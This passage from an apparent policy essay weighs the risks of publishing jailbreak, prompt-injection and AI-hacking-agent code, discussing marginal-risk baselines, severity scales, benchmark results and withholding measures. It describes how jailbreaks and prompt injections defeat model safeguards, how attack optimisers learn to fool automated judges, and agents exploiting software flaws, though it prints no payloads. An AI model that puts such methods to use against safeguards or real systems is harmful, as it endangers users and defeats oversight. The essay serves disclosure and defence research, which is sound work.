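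They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security more often than publishing software flaws does, because people can use AI to exploit social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. Packaged jailbreaks and prompt injections are attacks *on* AI systems, so this conclusion doesn't carry over directly, but the same conditions apply. Prompt injection is more like the master keys than an ordinary software flaw in how hard it is to fix.

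### AI attackers and defenders with the same information

Even when a flaw is in software, defenders who know about it may not be able to fix it well. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the same crash reports for 209 publicly disclosed flaws and asked them to either exploit or repair each flaw.

| Model | Flaws exploited | Flaws repaired |
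|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

Two of the three models made better use of the information when attacking than when defending. The third made slightly better use of it when defending, but that difference could be due to chance. A repair counted as a success if it stopped the crash, so a successful repair might not stop a different exploit.

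Newer models also worked on five pieces of software whose flaws had no public description or fix. Attack scores were higher than repair scores on three and lower on two. Telling the agents where in the code to look raised repair scores on three by 0.11 to 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1, and made no difference on the other two. Detailed disclosure can therefore sometimes help with repairs, and a location gives much less detail than a working exploit.

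In a further experiment, attackers and defenders took turns, and each could see the other's work. Attackers won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had just changed the code. Some of these wins may not reflect incomplete repairs, because the attacker also won if the repair broke the program, and Heldt and colleagues examined only five rounds closely enough to say what had happened. A separate count gives clearer evidence. After a defender had stopped the original exploit, another one still worked in 92 of 524 test periods (18%), though some of these periods covered unfinished repairs.

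Heldt and colleagues chose software they knew well, scored attack and defense by different standards, and tested agents working alone rather than people using agents. Their results therefore don't establish a general advantage for attackers, but they are evidence against assuming that defenders who see an exploit will promptly produce a sound fix.

### Three kinds of target

A model that a company offers only through an interface comes closest to meeting the conditions for publication. Attackers can easily use a jailbreak against it, but the company can change the model or its filters for every customer at once. Chao and colleagues found that a popular handwritten jailbreak worked 90% of the time on the open model Vicuna and never on OpenAI's models, and they thought OpenAI had probably blocked it because it was well known. But blocking one prompt doesn't remove the underlying weakness. When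 Kurakin and colleagues tested Gemini 4 Argon without its external filters, it resisted their strongest attack in only 66 of 100 scenarios.

Large AI companies can find many attacks themselves, and researchers can tell them about the rest privately. These companies therefore gain less from public release than do their smaller competitors and outsiders who want to check their claims.

Shared attack code is much less helpful for defending an open-weight model. Its developer can publish a safer version but cannot change the copies people already have, so attackers can keep using the old version and a published jailbreak will keep working on it. Publishing the jailbreak may still do little harm if attackers could already have removed the model's safety training or used a version without it.

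Prompt injection is different because the victim is whoever built a product on the model, and that person can switch to a newer version, though this may not be enough. Three recent open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, each resisted Kurakin and colleagues' strongest attack in only 1 of 100 scenarios. A public attack library may be very useful to attackers who don't have an attack like that, though those who do hardly need it. The product's builder needs protection outside the model, which a list of attacks doesn't provide.

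A small firm's application is the hardest to judge. Lohn (2025) notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that smaller organisations cannot afford large security teams or the most talented people. Like script kiddies, they gain more from code than from a paper. A firm with one programmer could run a packaged test it would never have built, but it usually can't retrain the model it rents.

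A small firm can change its own software, and for some attacks that is enough. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether attacks could make models reveal secrets they had been told to keep. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was a filter in the application's code, which checked each reply before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. A small firm can write such a filter because it knows which secrets to look for. The filter would not stop an agent from sending money to the wrong account, which needs a separate check before the payment goes out.

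Publication helps small firms most when the package includes a fix of this kind along with the attacks. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly suggest that researchers put extra work into defensive tools and release those more freely. Without a fix, a firm that runs the test may learn only that its product is vulnerable. Many firms will never run the test, and attackers can use the same package to find those firms.

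## Compared with what is the added risk small?

Developers who publish attack code usually argue that the attacks are already public, so the added or "marginal" risk is small. A marginal risk is a difference between two situations, in this case

uplift = E(harm with the release) − E(harm without the release)

where E stands for expected value, the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. The situation without the release is the baseline. Knowing that an attack is "already public" tells us little about the baseline until we also know how much work an attacker would still have to do, because that affects how many attacks take place.

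Murray and colleagues estimated how much AI adds to the risk of cyberattacks by first modelling each attack with no significant use of AI, then working out the difference AI made. None of the six release statements discussed earlier estimates the harm that would occur without the release. They also describe the increase as small or minimal without giving a unit, which can mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths is far worse for heart attacks than for shark attacks.

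### One release, four baselines

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people want to use a certain attack, and that the most each would spend to get it working ranges evenly from $0 to $2,500. Each attacker does $1,000 of harm on average. After a packaged version that costs $50 to install is released, 980 people attack and do $980,000 of harm. The uplift depends on what they could have used instead.

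| What attackers have without the release | Cost of a working attack | Attacks without the release | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description in print | $2,000 | 200 | $780,000 |
| Research code | $500 | 800 | $180,000 |
| An AI agent that can rebuild the attack | $100 | 960 | $20,000 |
| Another framework's package | $50 | 980 | $0 |

The code is the same in every row, and in every row its developer could truthfully say that the attack was already public.

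Several rows can apply at once, in which case the right baseline for a given attacker is the easiest route he could take. Research code is no use to someone who can't repair it, so his baseline may still be a published description, even though a skilled attacker could have the same code running in a day.

A published description of the attack is the weakest reason to call the uplift small, yet several of the six release statements rely on it. Existing research code is a better reason, but only if it works outside the setting it was written for.

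The best basis for calling the added risk small is another framework's package that contains the same payload and that anyone can download. A new collection may still add some risk by putting scattered attacks behind one interface.

The agent baseline is the newest and the hardest to estimate. An agent can rebuild a typical published jailbreak in about half an hour, but with exploits, the model may refuse or fail. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on tasks built from known software flaws. Five of the seven closed models refused every request the researchers classed as risky. The three open-weight models rarely refused, and they succeeded on 59% to 64% of the risky requests whose results the researchers could check.

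An attacker with one of those open models therefore has a real alternative to published exploit code, though the model fails more than a third of the time. The models may succeed less often on flaws without a public exploit, because many of the tasks came from public collections of exploits that may have been in the models' training data.

### What a sound comparison needs

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for judging the marginal risk of releasing a model's weights. Adapted to attack code, they are:

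1. Identify the threat, including who would use the code and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without the release.
3. Describe the defences that exist without it.
4. Give evidence of how much the release adds, in light of that risk and those defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They add that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't show by itself that open models increase the risk. The same standard should apply to a developer who says a release does not increase the risk.

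Cybench's release statement completes some of the steps. Zhang and colleagues identify the threat as malicious actors using the agent against real systems, but they don't say which actors or what resources they have. On existing risk, they name earlier releases and judge their own similarly risky, "and possibly less". They report how well the agent performs and warn that this could change. They say little about existing defences beyond noting that defenders can use such agents too.

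Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems.

In one of their two worked examples, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had tools such as Metasploit and defenders could use the models too. In the other, they found a considerable added risk from sexual images of real people made without consent. People had long been able to make such images with Photoshop, but open models made it much easier for non-experts, and good defences were hard to find.

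The second example should worry developers who rely on their attacks already being public. Attackers had the ability for years before the models appeared, but making it easy still did a great deal of harm. Packaging an attack also makes an existing ability easier to use, though it does much less damage if the attack fails against current systems.

The baseline can also be a different kind of release. A developer who compared open release with gated access, for instance, would have to ask how well the gating works. Kapoor and colleagues make this point about closed models, whose safeguards people often get around.

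They acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh benefits against risks. It also doesn't count what society loses if a developer withholds something. So a small uplift for attackers doesn't by itself justify a release that helps nobody, and a larger one might be acceptable if defenders gain a lot.

### How small releases add up

Cybench's developers said releasing it added minimal risk, partly because others had already released similar code. Two years later, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) released *MobileCybench*, a benchmark that tests whether agents can find and exploit flaws in 13 Android apps. They write that they weighed the risks of release as the developers of Cybench and another benchmark, BountyBench, had, and "follow their choice to release". Andy Zhang is the first author of all three papers, so he is partly following his own precedent.

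*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that developers who justify each open-weight model release by comparing it with the last one are on a "slippery slope", and that the total risk could grow exponentially.

The arithmetic is simple. If each release removes a share s of the remaining cost of an attack, then after n releases

remaining cost = original cost × (1 − s)^n

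With s = 10% and n = 10, about 35% of the original cost remains. For the invented $2,000 attack that exists only in print, ten such releases cut the cost to about $697 and raise the number of attacks from 200 to about 721. The first release adds 80 attacks and the tenth adds 31, because 10% of a smaller cost is fewer dollars. Each developer can therefore truthfully report a small uplift, smaller than the one before it, even though the ten releases together add 521 attacks.

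Companies that release AI models have the same problem. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* compares a baseline without modern AI to one that includes the riskiest models already available. Developers are inconsistent about which they use. If they move towards the second, each new model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to competitors' models when assessing marginal risk. A company that does this might weaken its safeguards because a rival had released a similar model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues can't imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it weaken its safeguards because a competitor had killed more people.

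They also point out that risks can compound, since someone might do more harm with two models together than with either alone. Attack code can compound too. A jailbreak library could get a model to run a hacking framework it would otherwise refuse to run, so the two releases together would provide more uplift than the sum of what each provides alone.

The usual reply is that refusing one release does not undo the others. This is true but incomplete. The tenth developer controls 31 attacks, not 521, and if the release prevents more harm than those 31 attacks cause, withholding it makes things worse. Williams and colleagues criticise how companies use the same reasoning, but accept that it seems intuitively reasonable for them.

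But the reply is much weaker when the other releases haven't happened yet. Suppose three teams each have an independent 80% chance of packaging a new attack. The chance that at least one does so is 99.2%. If one team refuses, the chance falls only to 96%, so each team can say that its own refusal would hardly matter, even though the chance would fall to zero if all three refused.

People disagree about how much responsibility this leaves each of them with. In the discussion of *marginal risk is bs*, a LessWrong forum post about AI companies, one participant estimated that with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total. Another replied that this doesn't hold. The three teams are a counterexample, because each one's refusal changes the chance by 3.2 percentage points, about one thirty-first of the total. The critic still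 has a point, because each team can have a tiny marginal effect while the group has a very large one.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies take into account the risk they expect from competitors, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to. One way to avoid this is to follow Shevlane and Dafoe's advice and ask what the whole field should do.

Releases also influence one another. MobileCybench cites Cybench as a precedent, so Cybench's full uplift includes the uplift from whatever part of later releases would not have happened without it. This additional uplift may be small, and nobody can measure it precisely, but release statements omit it.

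### A baseline can expire

Cybench's developers also argued that the risk was limited because agents could not complete difficult tasks, but by April 2026 they could. Riegler and colleagues cite two evaluations from that month in which the UK AI Security Institute tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10. On separate expert-level tasks, Mythos Preview scored 68.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners, but GPT-5.5 was available to the public.

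MobileCybench adds evidence from real software. The best agent, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, had two attempts at each app, two hours per attempt, and only the compiled app to work from. It broke at least one of the app's security rules in 7 of 13 apps when it could install a malicious app on the victim's phone, and in 2 of 12 when it had only an ordinary account on the app's server. Building and running the benchmark also uncovered 23 previously unreported flaws. These tests differ too much from Cybench to put the results on one scale, but they clearly show that agents can do difficult work.

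A developer cannot take back published code when the justification for publishing it no longer holds. Old attack texts usually stop working, but a hacking agent's harness can become more effective because its user can replace the old model with a better one. Someone who downloaded Cybench's agent in 2024 could connect it to a model from 2026.

This progress doesn't mean that Cybench's release turned out to be harmful, because it has also given attackers alternatives. MobileCybench ran some of its tests with OpenCode, an open-source coding agent that anyone can download, so an attacker today has little need for a hacking agent from 2024. The uplift from Cybench's release has probably shrunk, even though the total danger from AI hacking has grown.

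One of Cybench's reasons for its decision, the weakness of agents, plainly no longer applies, which matters more for later releases. MobileCybench adopts that decision without saying which of the reasons still apply. However, it withholds the agents' exploits and run logs, so its approach doesn't rely on precedent alone.

Kapoor and colleagues' judgement about the search for software flaws is also dated. In early 2024 they knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated this search with open models. Riegler and colleagues cite a system called AgentFlow that has since used an open-weight model to find ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser, although this took researchers a week with 192 graphics processors. Kapoor and colleagues stated their assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence, and that assumption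 now needs rechecking.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds little risk if it only replicates what is easily available elsewhere, but says that a comparison made at release does not show how much harm may follow. It recommends specifying what would trigger a new evaluation. For attack code, a trigger might be the first open-weight model that completes tasks the original agent could not. The developer could not recall the code by then, but could reconsider whether to keep improving it.

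### A severity scale with a moving baseline

A dispute over baselines in June 2026 involved two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The US government used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to them, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers to comply. According to Riegler and colleagues, Anthropic understood the cause to be a jailbreak that essentially asked a model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws were simple and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, after its researchers had tested the safeguards.

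Two days later, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with partners. The scale rates a jailbreak on four factors:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill someone who knows the jailbreak needs to produce a working attack.
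- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the jailbreak.

The four scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the level, for instance if there is no quick fix, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0. Riegler and colleagues say a finding scores zero if a public tool gives an equivalent result in a reasonable time, in an equivalent harness, and without extra expert help.

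Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then would have been serious if no other tool could find it. A jailbreak that gets a model to do the same today scores zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. The level changes "because the baseline moved", even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

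Developers can mean two things by "already public", and these affect the severity score differently. The severity is zero if attackers can already get the same *result* with public tools, but it goes up if the *jailbreak* is public, because a public jailbreak gets the full score for discoverability. Developers who package known jailbreaks usually mean that the jailbreak is public, which is not reassuring on this scale.

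The scale is designed to rate jailbreaks rather than decisions to publish them, but a developer could use it to assess a release by scoring the jailbreak twice, with and without the release. If the jailbreak is already public, packaging it can't raise its discoverability, and the main change would be in ease of weaponisation, the factor that release statements most often neglect.

The scale is less suitable for this purpose because capability gain depends heavily on whether the output would help experts, while ready-made code matters most to people with little skill. The scale also measures severity against the tools available at the time, so it can't detect how attackers' capabilities build up over time. As public tools improve, the same jailbreak can fall from level 3 to level 0 even if attackers overall have become much more dangerous. Using current tools as the baseline is sensible for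 a company deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but less so for a field deciding how much attack code to publish.

Anthropic also has an interest in the zero rule, since it had just defended its own models with the same argument. The rule is still reasonable, but it would be better if someone other than the model's developer decided which public tools count as equivalent.

### Judged success and usable harm

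An estimate of uplift also depends on what counts as harm. In the jailbreak tests by Riegler and colleagues, an automated judge counted many of Claude Sonnet 4's answers as successful jailbreaks, but a researcher who read them found no actionable harmful content.

Software produced the attacks by revising them over 15 rounds and keeping those that scored best. The success rate against Claude, as scored by the judge, rose from 6.7% in the first two rounds to 46.7%, but the researcher's reading suggests that the software had mostly got better at satisfying the judge.

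Riegler and colleagues cite other work that supports this. One study found that a jailbreak can make a model's answers less accurate, by up to 92% on reasoning tasks. Another found that automated judges still counted most answers as successful jailbreaks after the researchers removed all the facts and left only a malicious tone.

If a packaged attack scores 20 points higher than the best public alternative, the increase in usable harm could therefore be anywhere from nothing to the full 20 points. A standard discount won't correct this, because the judge was far more wrong about Claude than about GPT-4o. Someone has to read the answers from both attacks and apply the same standard to them. Riegler and colleagues may also have missed some harm, because the researcher read only the answers that the judge had passed.

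### How much work does an artifact save?

Saebo and colleagues come closer to measuring usefulness. Their Task Weaponization Score rates how much work remains before someone could use a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that a software flaw is real) in an attack.

At level 1, the demonstration only shows that the flaw exists and can be reached, for instance by crashing a program. At level 2, the attacker controls some effect, but too little to achieve their aim. At level 3, the attacker gains a powerful, reusable ability, such as control over what the program does next. At level 4, the demonstration already achieves the attacker's aim or needs only trivial changes to do so.

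To test the score, Saebo and colleagues asked two models to build working exploits, with and without a proof of concept to start from.

| Level | Model | Exploits without the proof of concept | Exploits with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 14 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| 3 | MiMo V2.6 Pro | 11 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| 4 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15 of 27 | 26 of 27 |
| 4 | MiMo V2.6 Pro | 21 of 27 | 26 of 27 |

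This comes closer than any release statement to measuring uplift as defined above, because the runs without the proof of concept show what an agent can do anyway. Across both models, the proof of concept raised success from 52% to 73% at level 3 and from 67% to 96% at level 4. The models also used far fewer tokens when they had it, so it helped even where they would have succeeded without it.

At each level, the model that did worse on its own gained more. If this holds generally, published exploit code will add less as agents improve, and will most help attackers who have weaker models. Two models and about 50 flaws are too few to be confident of that, and at level 4 the stronger model had little room to gain. The experiment also provides no direct evidence about people working without an agent.

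A developer could use the score to describe a package's contents more precisely than "known" does, but assigning a score takes judgement. Three security experts rated each proof of concept, and any two of them agreed on the level only 52.5% of the time. They agreed 82.4% of the time on whether it belonged in the lower two levels or the upper two. Developers who score their own releases should therefore get a second opinion, especially when the score is near the line between levels 2 and 3.

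The score also doesn't reflect what is already available elsewhere. An exploit that has been in Metasploit for years can be at level 4 and still add almost no risk when another framework packages it. A level 3 demonstration of a flaw with no public exploit could add much more.

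## Which parts of a release can be withheld, and to what effect?

Developers who argue that withholding attack code does more harm than good tend to compare full release with no release. Several projects from 2026 made partial releases instead. The withheld material ranges from about a hundred harmful chatbot answers to every attack in the benchmark.

### Harmful answers and raw logs

Riegler and colleagues plan to publish their harness, the agents' roles, the attack strategies, the rubric for judging harm and the score of every attack under an open licence. They will withhold only the text of the 103 GPT-4o answers that one of the researchers found actionably harmful, which other researchers can request. In their view, these answers are the harmful material itself and add nothing to the framework's value for defenders.

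They considered gated access for the whole framework but rejected it for three reasons. The first is that releasing the framework gives attackers little extra help, because anyone could rebuild its components from the paper. Its best results did, however, take months of design work.

Their second reason is that a gate would most hinder regulators, purchasing teams and poorly funded defenders, while barely affecting well-funded attackers. They add that it would make independent tests of AI companies' claims depend on the companies themselves. That doesn't follow, because the researchers could run the gate without involving any AI company. Their third reason is that a gate would only delay attackers, and defenders need the framework soon too. This is true, but it doesn't show which side would lose more by waiting.

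Riegler and colleagues had reservations about this decision because of what they call the elicitation gap. A developer who tests a system learns only what their own prompts and harness got out of it, and someone with a better harness may get more. The researchers accept that this gap makes restricting access to a model a rational hedge. It also applies to their own framework, since they can't know what someone else will achieve by connecting it to a stronger model.

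Withholding the harmful answers probably does little to stop attackers, who can use the published strategies to get similar answers from any equally vulnerable model. It also makes the paper's count of usable harm harder to check, because the answers are the evidence for that count and a sceptic has to ask for them first.

Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, tested ordinary coding agents on 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications. They released the harness, the prompts, a table of all 1,456 attempts and two redacted logs. They withheld the full logs to avoid releasing an unnecessary collection of exploit payloads. But the applications are public, and their best agent solved 96 of the 104 tasks in a single pass that cost about $70, so anyone can produce a similar collection cheaply. The payloads are also of limited use against other software. Withholding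 the logs mainly hurts researchers who want to know why agents fail. Dhakal and colleagues recommend that future papers include enough logs for that purpose, and two are far too few.

### Working exploits for real apps

MobileCybench contains more material worth withholding, because its 13 targets are real Android apps, some with more than ten million downloads. When Zhang and colleagues wrote their paper, the apps' maintainers had confirmed 12 of the 23 new flaws the project uncovered and patched 7.

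Zhang and colleagues could still release most of the benchmark because it scores attacks with probes, small programs that check after each attack whether the app has kept its security guarantees. One guarantee is that only the home-automation app can tell the server where the owner's phone is. A probe detects the damage without describing the flaw that allowed it. The team therefore publishes the harness, the 13 apps with their servers and all 495 probes, along with pairs of flawed and repaired builds for five flaws that are already public. They withhold the agents' exploits and run logs, and will add the remaining pairs of builds as fixes ship.

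Outsiders can run the benchmark and get a score, but for most of the flaws they can't tell whether two agents found the same one, because that requires the missing builds.

Withholding the exploits does more to protect the apps' users from flaws that only one agent found than from flaws that every tested agent found. All five agents found the same four flaws, and each attempt lasted at most two hours. If any of those four is still unpatched, someone with the published harness and a good model could probably find it again within hours.

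### A benchmark that keeps known attacks secret

MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces benchmarks, withholds far more. It also kept the attack texts in version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark private, saying it was following cybersecurity norms. This explanation is weak because coordinated disclosure in cybersecurity normally ends with publication.

Maple and colleagues give fuller reasons for version 1.0, which measures how eight open-weight models respond to 264 harmful requests, first as written and then disguised by jailbreak techniques. The team implemented 12 existing techniques from papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions. Yet it does not reveal which techniques it chose or which it applied to each request. It also withholds the finished prompts, the templates, the procedures for making them and the code. The team does publish each model's overall grade and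 resilience gap, the scoring rules and the error rates of the automated judge. It reports results by type of harm or attack only as averages over all the models.

Before releasing information, the team asks whether it only documents a weakness or "materially reduces the effort, expertise, or resources" needed to exploit it. A finished template can fail this test even when its technique is public, because it saves an attacker the work of finding effective settings. For each technique, the team tried the published settings on about 15 practice requests and three models, then kept the settings that succeeded most often.

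Publishing only the list of techniques would tell an attacker little about which ones work best, because the team chose them to cover eight categories of jailbreak. The better reason to keep the list secret is that AI companies could otherwise prepare their models for exactly those techniques.

For each type of harm, Maple and colleagues considered its severity, scale and reversibility, whether the content has any lawful use, and how skilled the likely attackers are. They also asked whether attackers mainly lack information or materials, since instructions do little for someone who can't get the materials. Weapons of mass destruction worried them because the worst outcomes are catastrophic and a lack of specialised knowledge holds attackers back. For that category, they expect to keep publishing only averages across all the models.

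The team scrutinised child sexual exploitation equally closely, because such content has no lawful purpose, but decided differently. It expects to publish results for individual models in a later version, because child-safety experts said those results would help organisations that respond to this abuse.

The team judged every item by its worst realistic harm instead of its typical harm, and treated each decision to publish as irreversible. There is a good argument for caution, since a developer can publish withheld material later but can't recall what is already out. But looking only at the worst case ignores how likely it is. Almost any attack material has an alarming worst case, so the team's judgment depends heavily on what it counts as realistic. Waiting also does irreversible harm, such as leaving outsiders unable to properly check the benchmark for a year.

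Some results are withheld for reasons unrelated to attackers. A member organisation suggested that sensitive results for individual models should come with margins of error, and the team agreed. The team can't yet calculate adequate margins, partly because the automated judge makes too many mistakes, so it is withholding those results.

Secrecy about the judge also makes the benchmark's results harder to verify. On a set of human-labelled answers, the judge flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. At that error rate, it would flag more than a third of answers even if all of them were safe, yet the benchmark reports an unsafe rate of only 18.65% under attack. The labelled answers may have been harder to judge than the rest, but outsiders can't check this because the team withholds the judge's component models, prompts and thresholds.

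Another problem is that one of the attacks used one of the eight tested models to generate its prompts, which may have made that model look weaker than it is. The team calculates that dropping this attack would not change the model's grade. Because the attacks were secret, outside readers could not have discovered the overlap if the team had not reported it.

Auditors with controlled access could catch such mistakes. MLCommons reserves the complete prompts, answers, scores and code for authorised auditors and researchers. Maple and colleagues mention only one use of this access, a member organisation's review of the attack code. An auditor from outside the consortium would be more convincing, particularly as a Google DeepMind employee co-wrote the paper and two of the eight models are Google's.

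### The same kind of material, published

Fang and colleagues also started from published jailbreaks, but with Jailbreak Foundry they released the code, the names of all 30 attacks and each attack's success rate against ten models. They call for responsible release practices but don't say what those would be. Wu and colleagues recommend that developers review the risks of each item and then decide what to publish and on what conditions, which is close to what MLCommons did.

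As long as Jailbreak Foundry is public, MLCommons' secrecy probably keeps few attackers from finding a ready-made jailbreak, since they can use any that works. The secrecy is much more effective at protecting the benchmark, because a company that wants a better grade without making its model safer has to guess which jailbreaks the benchmark contains.

That protection is incomplete because the 264 requests come from a public set of about 12,000. The team also tested only open-weight models, partly to control who kept copies of the prompts, so the benchmark has no results for closed models such as Claude or Gemini.

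*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) acknowledges that jailbreak researchers have hesitated to release their prompts, but defends JailbreakBench's public collection as training material. Prompts used for training, however, no longer make a fair test. MLCommons avoids this problem in its ordinary safety benchmark by dividing more than 24,000 prompts per language into a public practice set and a private test set. Developers of attack frameworks could split their prompts the same way.

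### What each measure stops

These projects rely on six measures, which differ a good deal in how much they achieve.

| Measure | What it stops | Whom it inconveniences | How someone could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing payloads | Copying by people who can't write their own | Researchers repeating a test | Rerun the harness or rebuild from the paper |
| Synthetic targets | Direct reuse of exploits on real software | Anyone who needs realistic results | Adapt the attack, which is hard for exploits and easy for jailbreaks |
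| Delay until a fix | Copying before the repair | Researchers waiting to publish | Find the flaw independently |
| Gated access | Casual downloading | Outsiders without credentials | Leak one approved copy |
| Licence terms | Misuse by people who obey licences | Companies and honest testers | Ignore them |
| Releasing results only | Nearly all direct reuse | Anyone checking the results | Rebuild from other public sources |

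Using **synthetic targets** makes exploits safer to publish. Riegler and colleagues planted their nine flaws in a program they had written themselves, so an input that triggers one of those flaws is useless against anyone else's software. The harness that found the flaws can still be used on other software. MobileCybench used private copies of real apps, which protected users during the experiments, but an exploit that works on a copy also works on a user's phone.

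**Delay** makes the most sense when somebody is working on a repair. Heldt and colleagues privately reported the real vulnerabilities in their study and are withholding the targets, exploit instructions, patches and logs while disclosure is pending. They concede that this limits outsiders' ability to rerun the experiments. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), which presents a harness for testing prompt injection, withholds its full attack suites until the final version of the paper is public. Because that date is unrelated to any repair, the delay helps defenders only if they happen to improve their products in the meantime.

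This measure is poorly suited to jailbreaks, even when a company could respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete way to report a jailbreak. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI (then called xAI) a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request. He included redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, but got only an automated reply.

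A researcher who waits for a fix under these conditions may wait indefinitely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want a time limit, after which researchers could describe their findings in general terms whether or not the company had acted. They also propose a clearinghouse that would grade reports by a common standard and notify all affected companies at once. They model it on CERT/CC, which has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988.

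Some believe that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Google says that fixes take "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Both may be right, because a company can block one prompt quickly but needs longer to remove the weakness behind it. Delaying the release of a new payload by a few months can therefore protect users from it. Delaying a package of old attacks does much less, because companies have already had time to block them.

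**Licence terms** restrict honest testers much more than criminals. Another reason MLCommons left out closed models was that the terms of some may prohibit adversarial testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that just probing a model for harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, so researchers may not feel safe reporting what they find.

**Releasing only results** prevents people from copying an attack, but attackers can still use the results to choose a target. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety organisation FAR.AI, gives the estimated cost of jailbreaking four named models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no jailbreak for under about $14,000 that worked reliably across such requests on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, while jailbreaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less.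 This ranking helps customers choose a safer model, but it also helps attackers find a weaker one. MLCommons avoids helping attackers in this way by withholding individual models' results by type of harm, but customers then can't make the comparison either.

### How well do gates work?

*A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) describes a typical access restriction. Its 1,554 prompts are sorted by whether they ask for working malicious code or only for security knowledge. The plan is to publish the software but give the prompts only to genuine researchers who request them through Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The maintainers of the four source benchmarks get 14 days to review the plan before anyone has access. Upstream authors can also have their prompts taken down within 30 days.

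Such a gate mainly protects the selection of prompts and their labels, because two of the four source benchmarks carry a licence that lets anyone redistribute their prompts. A takedown removes only the hosted copy, so people keep any copies they have already downloaded.

There is some evidence on how well restricting access to AI models works. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that only selected partners would get access to Claude Mythos Preview. Riegler and colleagues point out that by 30 April the UK AI Security Institute had found comparable hacking skill in GPT-5.5. By that measure, the restriction gained about three weeks. They accept that restrictions can still gain time for particular products. Restricting attack code might also work for longer than restricting a model, because companies compete to build better models and have less reason to duplicate somebody's payloads.

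Access restrictions can also block approved users. Zhang and colleagues had Anthropic's verified access for cybersecurity work when they ran MobileCybench, but Claude Opus 4.8 still refused in 25% of its runs and Claude Opus 5 in 42.4%. They saw no refusals in the available logs of the three agents that used other companies' models. Claude's scores are therefore hard to interpret, because a low score may partly reflect refusals rather than a lack of skill.

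OpenAI and Anthropic offer rewards for biological and chemical jailbreaks only to approved researchers, who must sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that these restrictions drive capable testers away, though their evidence is mostly complaints on an online forum. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks requires no confidentiality agreement and lets researchers publish once they have agreed the timing, so a jailbreak programme can work without strict secrecy.

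This evidence covers the drawbacks of gated access much better than it covers how many attackers are kept out. A developer who chooses gated access could improve the evidence with little effort by publishing how many people applied, how many got in, how long they waited and whether any copies leaked.

### If anyone can rebuild the code

The main objection to withholding code is that it is futile, because anyone can rebuild the code from the paper. Fang and colleagues' agents built 8 of their 30 jailbreaks this way, without any official code. Riegler and colleagues make the same argument about their own framework.

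The objection is correct for a short jailbreak whose template is printed in the paper. To withhold such an attack, a developer also has to leave the details out of the paper, as Maple and colleagues did, and then other researchers can't properly check the work.

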